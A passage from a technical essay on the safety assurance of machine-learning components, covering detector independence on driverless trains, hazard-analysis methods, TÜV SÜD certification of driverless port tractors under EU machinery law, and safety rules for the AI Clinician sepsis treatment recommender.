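The calculation treats the six detectors as independent, although they all look at the same stretch of track with the same kind of sensor. At that rate of encounters, the target allows the whole system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million, while a single detector misses 40,000 in a million. The system therefore fails its target if the other five detectors all miss more than about one in 33,000 of the obstacles that one detector misses. Obstacles such as a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast could plausibly make up a larger share of those misses.

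Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking for independence rather than assuming it. They expect the cameras to detect fog or snow, and they propose a statistical test for other sources of dependence. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a χ² test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network. The proposal is testable, but it tests the wrong thing. Two channels that both find the obstacle ought to rely on the pixels where the obstacle is, so a good pair could fail the test. Channels that use different pixels, such as those of the outline and the shadow, can still both miss an obstacle that has neither a clear outline nor a shadow. A direct count of joint misses would be more relevant, though it has the same need for data.

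They also point out that EN 50129, a European railway safety standard, accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. This seems sensible here, since a learned detector's misses are systematic. They propose certification under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for residual errors from machine learning. Europe's Rail's more recent *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) similarly assumes that the railway's existing safety barriers are fully independent of the automated train functions it analyses. This assumption is easier to defend for barriers that do not use the train's perception.

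### Three ways to list what can go wrong

A tree can only contain deficiencies that somebody has thought of. Researchers have proposed several ways to help analysts find deficiencies in learned components, and these differ mainly in where the analyst looks.

Smith, Denney and Pai, in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (2020), start from the component's output. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way in which that output can lead the system into a hazardous state. The classification asks whether the output is accurate, and whether the component is performing as it did in training and validation. Applied to the rover, it might give these entries:

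| | Accurate output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from validation | The network correctly reports no pedestrian, but a box is in the way | The network misses a distant child, as it sometimes did in tests |
| Not expected from validation | The network recognises someone much further away than in any test, and the rover stops needlessly | The network misses a person under an umbrella, an error no test had shown |

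The left-hand column is useful because a conventional FMEA starts from something going wrong. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, retells an example in which two aircraft approach head-on. By convention, both pilots turn right. A system might learn from experience that turning left usually avoids a collision. That rule would be reasonable, but the system would turn into the path of any pilot who followed the convention.

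The rows call for different remedies. Developers can address expected errors with better data, suitable penalties in training and more testing, while unexpected behaviour calls for run-time detection and safeguards in the rest of the system. Developers can't properly fill in the bottom row in advance, because once they can name a case such as the umbrella, they can test for it, and it moves to the top row.

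Another approach adapts HAZOP, the guide-word method behind Pumfrey's questions about software. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and YOLO to find its dock. They work at three levels:

- At the system level, "no action" in the flow of data from the camera can lead to an erratic trajectory. An acoustic guidance system is one remedy.
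- At the level of the machine-learning life cycle, "wrong label" can lead to low accuracy, and a sanity check on the labels may catch it.
- Inside the network, "wrong extracting" of features can come from an unsuitable setting, which tools that explain a network's output may help to locate.

They redefine some of the old guide words, so that "less" means too little data instead of too little water. They also add five new ones: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (by an attacker) and incapable (for data that nobody can label). They call problems at the two lower levels *latent hazards* because these can cause harm only through the rest of the system.

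The method's weak point is the connection between levels. Qi and colleagues look for matching guide words, so "no localisation" at one level suggests a link to "no action" at another. They concede that experts may choose different words for the same problem, and then the match fails. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes to threats and mitigations, but its figures are illustrative and they call its practical use an open challenge. Some of the remedies are also unfinished. One is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above an unspecified "X", and finding such a threshold was the hard part of the SMIRK case.

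Analysts can still use the results of a HAZOP to build a fault tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) does this for an underwater vehicle, with each hazard as a top event and each chain of events as a path through the tree. It suggests taking the safety target from the record of human divers or remote operators, but warns that the statistics may not exist.

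*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, analyses how a network is developed. It applies the *process FMEA*, which factories use to find weak steps in manufacturing. It divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and lists failure modes and mitigations for them. If a request for data omits something, the training set will too, so the request needs a clear definition of the problem. If the data arrive late, the model may learn from road conditions that are a season out of date. If the clocks of a camera and a laser scanner disagree, the combined data will show objects in the wrong place. Time stamps can prevent this. Teams then rank the failure modes by multiplying three scores, a method that has the same drawback as the car industry's FMECA,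 which also uses it.

Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that most of these mitigations are familiar to machine-learning engineers, but they complain that teams usually apply them after a model performs badly. A worksheet sets out the precautions beforehand, in a format that safety engineers already know how to review.

After people had used the method, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) revised it in *The ML FMEA in Action*. They added a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing the system's hazards, and another step for constructing the ground truth (the answers the model should learn) or the reward signal. Both additions fill serious gaps. The original process began with a request for data, so a team could complete it without identifying any accident the model might cause. The revision also includes new criteria for the three scores, because the traditional ones were ambiguous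 for machine learning, and maps the worksheets to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and two other documents. The paper illustrates the new steps with examples from an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

They call the method "proven", and the revisions suggest that teams have worked through it seriously. Use in several industries is evidence that a method is practical. Finding out whether it makes networks safer would require comparing the error rates of models developed with and without it.

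The approaches overlap less than their similar names suggest. Suppose the rover's network misses people in bright work clothes, as SMIRK's check did:

| Method | Likely entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard contribution modes | Wrong output, expected or not depending on the tests | Why the network misses them |
| HAZOP-like guide words | "Incomplete" data collection | Which data are missing |
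| ML FMEA | Incomplete data request, to be reviewed by experts on the vehicle's surroundings | Whether the experts think of clothing |

The ML FMEA entry comes closest to preventing the problem because it lists an action to take before training starts. The contribution mode is the easiest to put in a fault tree because it supplies the output that the tree needs. A team could reasonably use both, and the guide words would then add most at the system level, where HAZOP has been used longest.

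### Short lists of outputs, endless lists of triggers

The ways a pedestrian detector's output can be wrong are fairly easy to list. The detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there, give the wrong position, give the wrong label or respond too late. These five types of error would fit the propagation rules used for the 737, and an engineer could trace the effect of each one on the rover's brakes.

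The difficulty is with the inputs, because the event "network misses the obstacle" covers every combination of light, clothing, posture and background that could cause it, and nobody can list them all. Combining a weakness with its trigger in one deficiency keeps the tree readable but hides this difficulty. Zeller recognises the problem and suggests that separate elements for the weakness and the trigger are sometimes more suitable.

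Separate elements would also make the probabilities more accurate. Suppose a network misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles in daylight and 10 per cent at dusk. On a test set with 5 per cent dusk pictures, it misses 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 1 per cent, the figure in the rover example. If 40 per cent of the obstacles in service appear at dusk, the same network misses 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.3 per cent, about four times the figure in the tree. With separate entries for daylight and dusk, an analyst could correct the total for each new route. The correction works only for conditions that someone has listed, and only if the rate within each condition stays the same.

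Hardware failure rates can also change with temperature or vibration, so the problem is partly familiar. But manufacturers of valves and sensors know most of the conditions that matter and can test for them, whereas much of the work in analysing a camera network is finding those conditions.

The driverless-train project had far more resources than the toy rover but ran into the same difficulty. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 AI-specific concerns. The project found suitable methods for most of them but could not demonstrate control of four: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and drift in the data over time. It still needs a way to identify corner cases before it can test them. Methods for drift exist in the literature, but the project had not applied them.

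They also set aside the concern that the objects to be detected might change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is true of anatomy, but a regional train can stay in service for thirty years, and a detector trained today would have to recognise people in whatever they wear, carry and ride by then.

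## A driverless port tractor: outside certification of a learned safety function

A terminal tractor is a short, heavy truck that pulls trailers and containers around a port or logistics yard. Several companies now offer driverless versions, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has examined at least four of them. Unlike SMIRK and the toy rover, these are commercial machines with a named manufacturer and an outside assessor, but far less of the evidence about them is public.

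### Forty tonnes at 25 km/h

Energy tracing, the method that suited the Therac-25, also suits a tractor, because most of the danger is in its motion. The following figures are an illustration and describe no particular product. Suppose the tractor and its load weigh 40 tonnes, the system takes τ = 0.5 seconds to react to a person ahead, and the brakes slow the tractor at a = 3 m/s². At speed v, the energy is ½mv² and the stopping distance is

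vτ + v²/(2a).

| Speed | Energy | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total | Total if the person walks towards the tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 960 kJ | 3.5 m | 8.0 m | 11.5 m | 16.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 620 kJ | 2.8 m | 5.1 m | 7.9 m | 11.7 m |
| 12.5 km/h | 240 kJ | 1.7 m | 2.0 m | 3.7 m | 6.4 m |

The last column is based on an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Halving the tractor's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and its stopping distance to about a third.

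At 25 km/h, then, the detector has to find a walking person at 16 metres, in any light and weather the port works in. If the detector needs another half second of images to confirm a detection, the tractor covers another 3.5 metres. If it detects a stationary person only at 8 metres, the tractor hits them at about 16 km/h. At half the speed, the tractor would stop with more than 4 metres to spare. On a wet surface that halved the braking, the tractor would need nearly 20 metres at 25 km/h.

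Even if the detector fails completely, limiting the tractor to 12.5 km/h guarantees that its kinetic energy in a collision is at most 240 kJ and gives a person 11.5 metres ahead 3.3 seconds to step aside instead of 1.7. The guarantee requires a limiter that the network cannot override, such as a conventional controller that reads the wheel speed and cuts the drive.

The speed limit makes detecting people easier, but the tractor still needs a detector because a collision at low speed can still be fatal. A vehicle this heavy throws a person forward at roughly its own speed, so driving more slowly softens the first impact, but a wheel can still crush someone at walking pace.

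### What a laser scanner can guard

The conventional way to protect people from a driverless vehicle is a safety laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and triggers a stop if anything enters a set zone. It needs no training data because it does not have to recognise a person. *AGVR makes autonomous tractor safe for outdoor applications*, an account by the sensor manufacturer SICK, describes outdoor tractors that can pull 40 tons and have two such scanners covering their path. A safety controller monitors the tractor's speed and adjusts the scanners' zones so that they are longer at higher speeds.

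These scanners also have stated limits. The model on those tractors detects fog and triggers a safe stop when visibility drops below 50 metres, according to Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications*. Developers can seldom say so exactly when a camera network stops being reliable.

The drawback is range. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest speed at which a tractor can stop within a zone of d metres. With the same reaction time and brakes, it is

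v = √(2.25 + 6d) − 1.5,

in metres per second. A zone of 4 metres allows about 13 km/h. Fraunhofer IVI's *Mit 20 km/h autonom und sicher über den Betriebshof*, a German research institute's account of a project on driverless yards, makes the same complaint about existing designs, which mostly borrow their safety concepts from factories and so allow only low speeds. The project aimed for 20 km/h.

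This is the commercial case for a learned detector. Cameras and radar have a longer range, and a network can tell a person from a container that the tractor is supposed to approach. But at 25 km/h a short-range scanner is a poor backup, so nearly all the protection comes from the network. If the network misses someone and a scanner with a 4-metre zone takes over, the tractor uses up most of that distance before it starts braking, and hits the person at about 24 km/h.

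### What TÜV SÜD examined

In November 2024, the Munich company Fernride announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its hazard and risk analyses, safety concept, safety function specifications and validation plan as a first stage of certification (Fernride, 2024). In July 2025, it reported that it had received a TÜV SÜD certification under the EU's old Machinery Directive and approval from the Estonian Transport Administration (Fernride, 2025). That month, the company also began moving three tractors at a port near Tallinn to driverless operation.

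TÜV SÜD's own release describes an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept and calls it a "key intermediate step", so "certification" overstates the result. The full conformity assessment, and the CE mark that a product needs for sale in the EU, were still to come. Fernride is not solely responsible for the confusion, since TÜV SÜD's head of machine safety also refers to certification in Fernride's announcement.

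Fernride's *The Road to Industrialisation of Autonomous Trucking in Logistic Yards* (2024) explains how the company built its safety case. Its engineers first describe the operational domain, including unusual local conditions such as containers hanging from cranes. They then score each risk by its severity, how often people are exposed, how likely the event is, and how easily someone could avoid it. They reduce the risks and score them again. The company prefers technical measures to operating rules and lists slowing down as one way to make accidents easier to avoid. This is ordinary machine safety practice and would be much the same for a tractor without a neural network.

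It is harder to find out what does the detecting. Fernride says that it uses automotive-grade radar and cameras from the supplier Continental, but does not tie them to particular safety functions. Fernride's *Keeping Your Terminal Safe While Automating Operations* mentions only "advanced sensors". The company also has remote operators, and planned for each to watch four trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe*. These operators can help a truck that is stuck behind a bird, but they can hardly protect a pedestrian 11.5 metres ahead, because the tractor would reach that person in 1.7 seconds.

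EVMagz, a trade publication, reports that Embotech's tractor passed a TÜV SÜD type examination that allows CE marking for production use. Embotech has published a clearer division of labour between two software paths, in which an AI system drives and a "deterministic safety path" guards it. This is the arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, provided the guard can detect people without a learned component of its own. Embotech mentions redundant perception but does not specify how the guard perceives its surroundings.

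TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor made by Outrider, an American company, under a private scheme, the "AV Conformity Framework", rather than under EU machinery law. Osborne (2025), in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment*, reports fourteen safety mechanisms for more than 200,000 hazards. The hazard count probably refers to combinations of hazard and situation, since a yard has perhaps a few dozen hazards in the usual sense of the word. Sharan (2025), in *Outrider unveils safety system for autonomous yard operations*, reports that the approach builds on the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

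The newest case tests the learned component directly. On 9 December 2026, Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reported that TÜV SÜD had certified a terminal tractor from Oxa, an Oxford company, under the new Machinery Regulation. It is the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that these functions include perceiving the surroundings and avoiding collisions, and that the assessment also covered protection against cyberattack.

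| Tractor | What TÜV SÜD assessed | What the learned part does | Conventional protection made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernride | The safety and cybersecurity concept, under the old Directive | Its share in the safety functions is undisclosed | Obstacle sensors, with no word on which are safety-rated |
| Embotech | The tractor, by type examination | Drives | A deterministic path that guards the AI |
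| Oxa | The tractor, under the new Regulation | Drives, perceives and avoids collisions as a safety function | None named |

Oxa's announcement fits at least two designs. In one, the network alone determines whether the tractor should brake for a person. In the other, conventional scanners cover the last few metres and the network detects people farther away. TÜV SÜD would have had to hold the network to a much higher standard in the first design. Outsiders can't tell which design TÜV SÜD assessed, because the public accounts don't name any safety-rated sensors.

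They also don't give the tractor's top speed, the distance at which it must detect a person, the rate at which it may miss one, or the weather in which it must stop working. A reader could use the speed and distance to repeat the calculation above, and a port could use the miss rate to compare the tractor with a human driver.

Certifiers normally keep such material confidential, and a competitor could learn a lot from it, so withholding it is no sign of a weak assessment. But outsiders could find the mismatch between SMIRK's requirement and its test only because the developers had published both. If TÜV SÜD's files contain a similar error, only TÜV SÜD or Oxa can find it.

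Unlike SMIRK's safety case, the certificate does provide a company that is accountable for the result. Oxa signs the declaration of conformity as manufacturer of the whole vehicle, so it cannot disclaim responsibility for the driving software by treating it as another company's part. Each port or warehouse must still assess the risks on its own site. This division of responsibility is sensible, but an operator who does not know the detector's limits will struggle to judge whether a blind corner or a badly lit gate is acceptable. The first of these tractors are on their way to Dubai, where EU machinery law does not apply.

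### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It adds requirements on cyberattacks and on autonomous systems, as TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. A manufacturer must meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. It can do all of this itself for most machinery, but for certain categories in Annex I it must bring in a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products.

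Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared". The Regulation's wording is narrower. Annex I covers safety components, and systems built into machinery, that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A learned route planner with no safety function is outside this category. A learned detector that stops the tractor for people performs a safety function, so it falls within the category only if its behaviour is "self-evolving".

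Developers freeze the weights of most such detectors after training, so the same image produces the same output until someone installs a new version. Read literally, "self-evolving" describes a system that changes itself in use. A frozen network would then fall outside the category, and the manufacturer could certify it without an outside body. A broader reading includes frozen networks because their behaviour evolved from data during training, and it takes the reference to machine learning as describing how that happened.

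The literal reading fits the wording better, but the broader one makes more sense as safety policy, because a frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning and depends as much on its training data. Most of the problems in the SMIRK and TaxiNet cases came from frozen networks.

Regular updates complicate the question. FreightWaves reports that Fernride's system receives continuous over-the-air updates, with the AI learning from unusual cases in operation. Even if each version is frozen when it reaches the truck, the fleet's behaviour changes from month to month in response to what the trucks encounter. The word "partially" might cover this, although people presumably decide what goes into each release.

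Oxa's certificate does not settle whether the law requires an outside assessment, since a manufacturer can have good reasons to get one voluntarily. Business Quarter notes that certification gives customers and insurers evidence about a specified configuration. A manufacturer with a frozen safety network would still be wise to plan for a notified body, at least until the European Commission or a court rules that none is required.

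### What changed in July 2026

Machinery containing AI used to fall under two sets of EU rules, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, largely removed the overlap. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annexes where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

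From January 2027 a notified body may have to assess a learned safety function, but the detailed AI requirements could arrive as late as August 2028, more than eighteen months later. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, and a product that meets those counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. According to the amending regulation, late standards caused delays to the AI Act, so this option may not help much at first. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advised manufacturers in May to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to follow the state of the art to limit their liability.

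The new requirements will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For a safety component, that classification depends on whether the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector does not need a notified body, the future AI requirements probably won't apply to it either. The AI Act defines AI systems as ones that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which includes networks that never adapt, so it would be odd if the wording of machinery law unintentionally excluded them. The Commission could fix this when it writes the new requirements, or issue guidance sooner.

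The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only automation or efficiency does not count. Embotech's driving software could plausibly fall outside the definition, because a separate path is meant to provide safety. The narrower definition rewards sound design, since manufacturers have less to prove if they don't rely on the network for safety. It also gives them a reason to describe a network as automation when people's safety depends on it. An assessor can check for this by asking what would happen if the network failed to detect someone and nothing else intervened.

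### What an assessor can measure against

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, offers little help with learned components. Its software part lists artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who uses it anyway must justify the choice. The entry does not prohibit a pedestrian detector, since detecting pedestrians is not fault correction, but the standard's writers plainly did not have such detectors in mind.

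*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) confirms that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report lists the lack of a prior specification as one obstacle to verification. It also warns that a model which keeps improving in use moves away from the behaviour its developers tested, which is a good argument for freezing the network.

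The report's most useful tool for an assessor is its classification of how a system uses AI. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers the brakes for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
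| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that sorts test pictures |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that drives while a conventional guard watches |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A scheduling program on a separate computer |

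Going by the public descriptions, Oxa's network belongs at A1 and Embotech's driving software at C. The difference is large, but software at C can still affect safety indirectly. The report gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a guard fails once in 10,000 demands. If the driving network makes the guard act once in 1,000 hours, the tractor enters a dangerous situation without protection at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the guard has to act every hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times higher with the same guard.

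A second scale concerns the technology itself. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but known methods can make up the difference. For Class III, no such methods are known. A neural network that recognises people in camera images can hardly be Class I, so its developers have to argue for Class II. The report describes methods they might use, including supervision that keeps the system within safe limits, but as a technical report it sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot fail a product against it.

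Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to change that. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series in a joint group, which BSI, the British standards body, presents as one of the series' strengths. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An assessor of a port tractor would probably want the examples most, because they could show how much evidence is enough.

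### What a measured target would take

TÜV SÜD assessed Fernride's concept against ISO 13849, a machine safety standard that grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e. Level d, the second highest, requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/λ rule, Fernride's three tractors would have to run day and night for about 114 years to demonstrate that rate.

Performance levels mainly cover failures of control hardware, but an assessor could borrow the figure of 10⁻⁶ per hour as a limit on collisions caused by missed detections. Suppose a person is in the tractor's path once every 100 hours, with only the detector to protect them. The detector must then miss fewer than one such person in 10,000, which is a hundred times stricter than the 1 per cent target for the driverless regional train.

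This target is also testable, unlike the aviation targets. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets it takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A test track that staged one every five minutes around the clock would finish in about 15 weeks. The people in these encounters would have to crouch behind trailers, carry long loads and wear rain gear, as they do in a working port. A developer who releases an update every month would also have to show how much of the last 15 weeks of testing still applies to the new version.

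## A sepsis treatment recommender: hazards defined when the right answer is unknown

Doctors treating sepsis often cannot agree whether a particular dose was an error, whereas a port tractor that fails to detect a pedestrian has clearly made one. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and, if those are not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood. Too much fluid can cause organ failure, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

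The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a growing view that no single target suits every patient and continuing debate over how to balance the two treatments. Trials have not settled whether to give early fluids generously or sparingly, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. A developer therefore has no agreed list of correct doses to check a program against.

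### A table nobody can mark

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of both treatments. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They cut each record into four-hour blocks and sorted these into 750 groups of similar patient states. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports that the program chooses among 25 treatment actions for each state. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

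The resulting table has 750 rows, far fewer than the one for aircraft collision avoidance. But unlike the aircraft table, which came from an explicit model of how two aircraft move, it came from records of what happened to patients. Those records only partly contain the doctors' reasons for their choices.

Nobody can replay those patients with different doses, so researchers estimate the table's value by *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method gives each patient's record a weight, which is the product over all time blocks of

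(probability that the program gives the recorded dose) ÷ (probability that doctors give it).

A patient's record gets almost no weight if the program would seldom have given one of the doses the patient received. Suppose the doctor and the program agree in half of all four-hour blocks, independently from block to block. Over two days, they would agree in all 12 blocks for one patient in 4,096, or about four of the 17,083 patients.

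Such a method can also reward bad treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a program that never treats critically ill patients. Because doctors almost always treat them, the records of those who died get hardly any weight and the program scores well. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a related criticism from 2019. The usual treatments for the sickest patients have poor results because those patients often die anyway, while a rare and dangerous treatment may look good after a few lucky cases. The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that there was no evidence their program favoured the least sick patients, but they accepted that the evaluation is very difficult and may be biased.

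### Four things the program should not do

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked which doses would be plainly dangerous instead of trying to define the right dose. The team included doctors, safety engineers from York and some of the AI Clinician's developers, and followed the AMLAS method used for SMIRK. The program recommends doses of two treatments, so they looked for hazards from too much or too little of each. Expert clinicians refined the list over several rounds, using the medical literature and whatever evidence they could find in the records.

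Each hazard became a numerical rule. The table gives blood pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Rule | Forbidden action | When it applies | Decisions where it applied | Share where doctors broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
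| B | The maximum vasopressor dose, over 0.65 µg/kg a minute | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | No fluid | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 53.8% |
| D | The maximum fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The team compared the program's recommendations with what the doctors had done, and repeated the comparison with different blood pressure limits because no clear cut-off exists. The program broke rules A, B and D significantly less often than the doctors did. For rule C, the difference was not statistically significant.

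In total, doctors broke a rule in 21,489 of 984,269 decisions, or 2.2 per cent, and the program in 20,079. (The doctors' counts for the four rules add up to exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Decisions that broke two rules at once could account for this, or it may be a slip.)

The doctors' figure probably overstates how unsafe their decisions were. About 70 per cent of their breaches were of rule A, and these tended to involve patients who had less organ damage and were not sedated. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them, and their doctors may have withheld treatment deliberately. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the program is safer than doctors. The count of the program's own breaches is more useful, because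 anyone can check a recommendation against a rule without predicting what would have happened to the patient.

### Why a penalty left most breaches in place

The researchers then changed the reward. They deducted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records broke a rule, and retrained the program with *Q-learning*. This method estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and adjusts it towards

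r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ sets how much later rewards count. The penalty enters through r. The team found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the program's behaviour.

The retrained program broke a rule in 18,929 decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors and about 6 per cent fewer than the original program. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because the penalty discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

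That is a modest improvement for rules that describe obviously dangerous decisions. An invented example shows how so many breaches could remain. Suppose that in one state the program scores giving nothing at 80 points and a low dose at 60. If every untreated patient in that state has a blood pressure below 55, a 30-point penalty lowers the score for giving nothing to 50, and the program switches to the low dose. If only a third of them do, the average penalty is 10 points, and giving nothing still scores higher, at 70 to 60. The program then recommends giving nothing to every patient in that state, including those for whom the rules forbid it.

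A conventional filter would do better on these four rules. The rules involve only doses, pressures and fluid balance, so a short program could check each recommendation and block any that broke one. In recorded data this would reduce the breaches to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard, but it could fail if the blood pressure reading were wrong, as MCAS did when it received a false angle of attack. The filter would also need a safe fallback when it blocked a recommendation, such as giving no advice and calling a doctor.

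Off-policy evaluation scored the original program at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors at 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that they improved safety without substantially harming performance. They point out that some of the drop is automatic, because penalties lower the score. But the scoring is too unreliable to show how patients would fare under any of the three.

### What forbidden behaviour leaves open

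A full specification would give the right dose for every state, while a partial one gives a set F of forbidden pairs of state and dose and requires that (s, π(s)) is never in F, where π(s) is the program's advice in state s. A partial specification restores much of the traceability that learned components usually lack. A reviewer can trace rule D from the harm of excess fluid to the numerical limits, to the penalty or filter, and then to a count of breaches. Doctors can also agree on the rule even if they disagree about the best dose.

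However, the situations in the table make up at most 16 per cent of the program's decisions, and the rules allow all 25 actions in the rest. Leaving a patient with a blood pressure of 56 mmHg untreated breaks no rule, although the traditional target is 65. A program that always recommended moderate doses of both treatments, whatever the patient's condition, would also comply.

The rules also apply to one decision at a time. Rule D applies only after a patient has accumulated 10 litres, which takes about 42 hours at 240 mL an hour if none of it leaves the body. The counts come from patients whose doses were chosen by doctors. If the program had chosen the earlier doses, the patients would have reached different states, perhaps ones where it breaks the rules more often. Collision-avoidance researchers had to analyse whole encounters for the same reason.

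Festor and colleagues name further hazards that they did not include, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure. They also accept that some forbidden actions are occasionally right. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high, so an absolute ban under rule B could harm those patients. Adding rules and exceptions would help, but only if someone thinks of them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies mathematical verification to such programs, but this also depends on someone thinking of the rules and exceptions to check.

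### The doctor as a barrier

The doctor who reads the advice is the remaining protection against any hazard that the rules miss. There is now some evidence about how doctors respond to sepsis advice, whereas Boeing had no good evidence for its assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed doses for each one before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. They then asked the doctors whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

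Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior would reject the advice. Doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice, so not all of the requests counted in the 92 per cent show that they had spotted the danger. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

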